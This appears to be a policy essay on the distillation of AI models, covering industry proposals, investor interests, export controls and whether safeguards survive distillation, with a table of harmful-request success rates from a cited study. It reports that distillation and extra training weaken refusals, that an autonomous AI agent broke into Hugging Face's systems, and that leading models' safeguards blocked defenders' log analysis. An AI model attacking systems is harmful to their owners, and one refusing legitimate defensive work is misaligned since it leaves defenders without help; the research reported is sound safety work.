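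Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, said in September that he would do nothing about Chinese companies' distillation, according to 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Tan thinks leading models should count as a kind of public good because they are built on public human knowledge. He also thinks closed firms should protect their lead through pricing. But if the government did nothing, the contracts would remain in force, and the developers who obey them would still be at a disadvantage.

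Two other proposals try to help those developers without letting everyone distill from closed models. Sequoia Capital suggests that closed firms sell verified companies in the United States and allied countries the right to train on their models' outputs. The firms would meter and audit access, could delay it until some time after a model's release, and could exclude sensitive biological and cyber abilities. The second proposal concerns the protection from antitrust law that closed firms want so that they can cooperate against distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes requiring firms that use this protection to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then build on the models' parameters, which are more useful than answers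 alone.

Many of the people making these arguments would profit if those arguments succeeded. Of the 196 start-ups that Y Combinator presented in September, 149 worked on AI or machine learning, and cheap open models would lower their costs. Y Combinator signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that defends distillation as a legitimate technique while accepting action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it too, as did Nvidia, which sells chips for running models.

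Investors' interests differ, however. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Closed firms stand to gain if the government scrutinizes open ones more closely (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter later, according to Willison, who counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

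### Do safeguards survive distillation?

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that models built through unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the model they learn from. This is plausible, because some of Claude's protection comes from separate systems that block requests, and a model trained on Claude's text can't learn those. It can learn to refuse only from examples of refusals, which someone collecting answers about programming has no reason to gather.

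Most of the experiments instead examine whether distillation weakens safeguards the student already has. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small open models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and trained each on harmless instructions, with a larger model from its own family as the teacher. For comparison, they trained copies on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests.

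| Test and student | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled | Distilled, plain-text format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| SORRY-Bench, Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| SORRY-Bench, Gemma-2-2B | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
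| SORRY-Bench, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

Distillation made every student more willing to help with harmful requests. But in three of the six rows, training without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation, so much of the harm seems to come from further training of any kind. Removing the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, as shown in the last column, eliminated most of the damage but also much of the gain in usefulness. These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which closed providers don't supply.

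Tests of the models DeepSeek trained on R1's text gave similar results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled model did worse than the original on every safety test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a smaller loss, with accuracy at identifying risky content falling by 2.17% across six distilled models. Extra safety training then made those models safer than the ones they started from. *DART* (2026) reports that the teacher's safety properties "did not transfer automatically".

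Anthropic is probably right that distilled models don't inherit safeguards, but a developer who cares about safety can restore them. Blocking distillation would not add safeguards. A developer who lost access to Claude would train on another model's answers or use reinforcement learning, which could also weaken the model's refusals. Anyone who downloads the model can remove those refusals with more training.

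The better safety argument is that blocking would give defenders more time by delaying dangerous models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in July that a capable enough model might help attackers turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences take years to build. But if blocking widened the gap by only two to four months, as calculated earlier, it would provide a small part of the time defenders need. Amodei's remedy is to make developers test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

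### The incentive to invest, and the chip controls

Closed firms spend heavily on a model and earn the money back while customers have nothing as good. Let $C$ be the cost of developing the model, $T$ the months it stays on sale, $L$ the months before an open model matches it, and $a$ and $b$ the firm's monthly earnings before and after that. The firm's profit is

$$aL + b(T-L) - C$$

In an invented example, a closed model costs $2 billion and is sold for 12 months, earning $300 million a month until an open model matches it and $100 million a month afterward. The firm breaks even if its lead lasts four months and makes a $600 million profit if it lasts seven. So even a modest delay to open models could make a large difference to whether the next model is worth building.

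Distillation has not visibly reduced investment so far. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted most American venture capital in the same months that Anthropic recorded some of the largest distillation campaigns against Claude, although investors might have offered more without them. Thompson expects the leading firms to do well anyway, because the cost of running models will come to matter more than the cost of training them. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's Sol cost $30, but if Kimi uses twice as many tokens per answer, the customer saves nothing. A leading firm also has months to make its model cheaper to run before a rival matches it.

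Sokhansanj adds that closed firms benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data, so free-riding by others doesn't justify broad new limits. That is a fair reply to a claim of ownership, but it leaves open who will pay for the next model.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model to study an incumbent and a competitor that distils the incumbent's AI model. The paper suggests that when the incumbent can't reliably detect the copying, it can still protect itself to some degree by distilling its own model, which preserves some competition and therefore some of the benefit to users.

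The argument from export controls is stronger, but it is a reason to stop only Chinese companies from distilling, not American universities. Amodei says that because distillation saves computing power, it lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip bans and come within a few months of American models, though not overtake them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will gain a lasting military advantage, and he says that whether a developer publishes its weights is irrelevant to that danger. The most dangerous model might be one that an army keeps secret.

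There is also a case for leaving Chinese companies dependent. Lambert cites the investor Kevin Xu's argument that cutting them off would help the United States in the short term but might push them to learn the techniques they need to take the lead.

### How much lag can the check survive?

Open models restrain the leading firms in several ways, and some of these depend much less than others on having the newest abilities.

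To hold down prices, an open model only has to be good enough for the job. Anyone with servers can offer it, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute explains. Florian Brand, who co-hosts the podcast with Lambert, thinks both open and closed models are already good enough for a lot of programming. If a company pays an extra $20,000 a month for a closed model until an open one can do the same work, lengthening the wait from four months to seven costs it another $60,000, but it can still switch. Open models don't hold down prices for customers who always need the latest model. Lambert thinks a lag of a couple of months can be "a very, very big deal" in software engineering, and Brand expects the best models to dominate work such as drug discovery and new mathematical proofs for a long time.

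Outside researchers can often tolerate a lag of years. In 2026, Budathoki and colleagues used models from 2024 to study how distillation changed the way the models represent harmful requests internally, which required access to their parameters. But researchers can't use old models to study dangers that appear only with new abilities, and even an up-to-date open model wouldn't reveal a fault specific to Claude or GPT.

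Cyber defence is the hardest case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team ran the open GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 log entries. An older, weaker model was enough because safeguards, not a lack of ability, had stopped the American ones. It might not have been enough against an attacker with a much better model. A longer lag would hurt defenders who depend on open models if attackers have something better, but it would delay attackers who depend on open models just as much. The industry letter says that open models broaden defensive capability. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more than defenders.

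All this assumes that open models are a check on the closed firms, but a check that depends on those firms' answers was never fully independent. The firms can make the next open model worse, or delay it, by withholding those answers. Western users also depend on the Chinese companies that publish the models. Sequoia Capital cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. It also cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. Blocking distillation might eventually make open models more independent of American firms, if their developers built their own data and methods, but Western users would still depend on China. The Manhattan Institute's scheduled releases would reduce that dependence, but the closed firms would then supply the models that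 are meant to be a check on them.
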